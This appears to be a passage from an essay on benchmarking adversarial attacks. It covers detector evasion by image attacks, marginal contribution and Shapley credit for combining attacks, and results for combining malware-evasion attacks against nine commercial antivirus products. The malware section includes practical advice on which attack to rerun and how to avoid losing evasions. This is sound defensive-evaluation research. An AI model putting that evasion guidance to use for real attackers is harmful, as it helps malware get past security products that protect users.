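Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, asked whether an evaluator could test one attack and skip others that change images in similar ways and that succeed and get detected about equally often. They ran 12 attacks with many settings on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two classifiers, producing 22,200 altered images for each classifier. They measured each change with the four usual norms and eight measures of image quality, then ran the images through two attack detectors, MagNet and Feature Squeezing.

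The table gives percentages for five of the attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Detected by MagNet | Detected by Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| CW | 99 | 72.5 | 77.6 |
| HopSkipJump | 99 | 23.0 | 12.0 |
| Elastic Net | 100 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| DeepFool | 97 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

All five attacks almost always fooled the classifier, but MagNet detected nearly every PGD image and very few DeepFool images. Each figure covers all the settings tried for that attack, so part of the difference may come from the choice of settings.

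The 12 measures of change didn't sort the attacks into reliable groups. HopSkipJump and a similar attack, Boundary, grouped together on both classifiers. FGSM and its iterative version, BIM, grouped together clearly on one classifier but only partly on the other. Knowing which images from other attacks the two detection programs caught did not help predict which PGD images they would catch, though they caught so many PGD images that there was little to predict. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that leaving out almost any attack could make a test of a defence less valid. They call the result preliminary, and different measures might reveal useful groups.

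A year earlier, Puccetti had co-authored a more hopeful study, *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023). It reports that measures of image change predicted a detector's response with about 94% accuracy, and that norms alone were rarely the best choice. Both studies may be right. In the later study, the researchers trained their predictor on one attack and tested it on others, which is harder than predicting results for a familiar attack. An accuracy of 94% is also less impressive if the detector gives the same answer for most images.

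### What an attack adds to the others

An evaluator who already uses some attacks may not care which attack is strongest overall, only what a new one would add. Pendleton and colleagues describe a measure of this kind for defences: the share of attacks that a new tool detects and all the existing tools miss. The equivalent for an attack is its marginal contribution:

marginal contribution = (inputs on which the new attack evades and every attack already in use fails) ÷ (all inputs).

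If an evaluator already uses attack A from the photograph example, adding B gains nothing, because A gets every photograph past the detector that B does. Adding C gets photographs 9 and 10 through as well, which raises the combined success rate by 20 percentage points, even though C has the lowest success rate of the three.

An attack's contribution depends on which attacks the evaluator already has. B adds 60 points if the evaluator has no other attack, 50 if they have only C, and none if they have A. Averaging an attack's contribution over every order in which the attacks could be added gives a single number, called the Shapley value in game theory. Here that means sharing the credit for each photograph equally among the attacks that get it past the detector. A gets 3.8 photographs' worth of credit, C 3.3 and B 2.8. This number also depends on which attacks are included. If someone added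 an exact copy of A, A's credit would fall to about 2.6 and C would rank first with 2.9.

For the deepfake attacks, adding ARMOR to ARMOR++ would raise the number of successful images from 316 to 356, or from 44.3% to 49.9%. Adding AA-PGD instead would gain 23 images, and adding PBO would gain none. Using all 12 older attacks as well as ARMOR++ would bring the total to between 356 and 414, depending on how much their extra successes overlap.

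*A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* tests combinations of attacks on nine commercial antivirus products, using 530 malicious files that all nine detected before modification. Used alone, Gym-malware, which learns by trial and error which changes to make, evaded the products 44.11% of the time on average. GAMMA section-injection, which inserts parts of harmless programs, averaged 10.92%, and Full DOS, which alters bytes near the start of the file, averaged 1.27%.

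The researchers then ran a second attack on the files that were still detected after the first. The last column compares each combination with the better of its two attacks used alone.

| First attack | Second attack | Combined evasion rate (%) | Gain over first attack (points) | Gain over better attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-malware | Gym-malware | 58.34 | 14.23 | 14.23 |
| Gym-malware | GAMMA | 49.22 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
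| Gym-malware | Full DOS | 46.16 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| GAMMA | Gym-malware | 46.97 | 36.04 | 2.86 |
| Full DOS | Gym-malware | 38.69 | 37.42 | −5.42 |

These gains are not quite marginal contributions, because the second attack started from files that the first had already altered. Full DOS added 2.05 points after Gym-malware, more than the 1.27% it achieved alone. If both attacks had started from the original files, Full DOS could have added at most 1.27 points, because it could only add files on which it succeeds alone. Perhaps Gym-malware's changes left some files close to the threshold.

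Applying two attacks to a file in sequence can also make evasion less likely. Running Full DOS before Gym-malware gave a lower evasion rate than running Gym-malware alone. An attacker could avoid this loss by running each attack separately on the original file and keeping whichever version evaded detection.

On these averages, the best choice for someone with time for one more attack is to run Gym-malware again. Another run added more than either GAMMA or Full DOS and took about 6 seconds per file, excluding training time, compared with 118 for GAMMA and 169 for Full DOS. A weak attack should therefore be compared with another run of the strong one rather than with no further attack.

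A weak attack can still be worth keeping. Each further run of a strong attack tends to help less, and some files may resist it however often it runs. The defender may also learn to stop the strong attack. In the photograph example, B adds nothing to A, but if the company updated its detector so that A never worked, B and C together would still get all ten photographs through, five of them only because of B.

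### One score or a profile

A team with time to run only one attack can choose it more easily with a single score than with a table of 26 measures. If the community fixes the score in advance, researchers also can't pick whichever measure makes their own attack look best.

Sometimes the weights don't affect the ranking. Gym-malware had the highest evasion rate on all nine antivirus products, so it would come first under any weighting. Its lead may be partly due to the experimental setup, since its files were prepared on a different model from those of the other attacks. Second place is less certain, because GAMMA section-injection came second on eight products but fell behind another attack on the ninth.

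When the weights do matter, they are easiest to defend if they come from a particular decision. Suppose a website's moderators reject any photograph with an SSIM below 0.8. All of A's successes are then worthless, and B beats C by 60% to 50% without anyone having to choose a value of *w*. Similarly, an attacker's profit or a company's expected loss uses prices to put different things on one scale, even if those prices are uncertain.

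People use a public leaderboard to make different decisions, which makes any one set of weights harder to justify. Weighted success rate would rank B first of the three attacks, but an evaluator who already had A would gain nothing by adding B. Curl and colleagues plan to combine success, image quality and the size of the change into one score. If these three measures are as weakly related as their results suggest, the ranking will depend heavily on the weights they choose.

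The alternative to a single ranking is a profile that lists an attack's success rate, the resources it uses and the knowledge it requires separately. Researchers should also publish the result for each input, because averages don't show which inputs more than one attack succeeds on. Attack B gets 60% of the photographs past the detector and attack C gets 50%, so the two together could get anywhere from 60% to 100% past it, and the results for each photograph show that they get 100%. A leaderboard that publishes these results can still display one ranking, and anyone who disagrees with its weights can calculate another.
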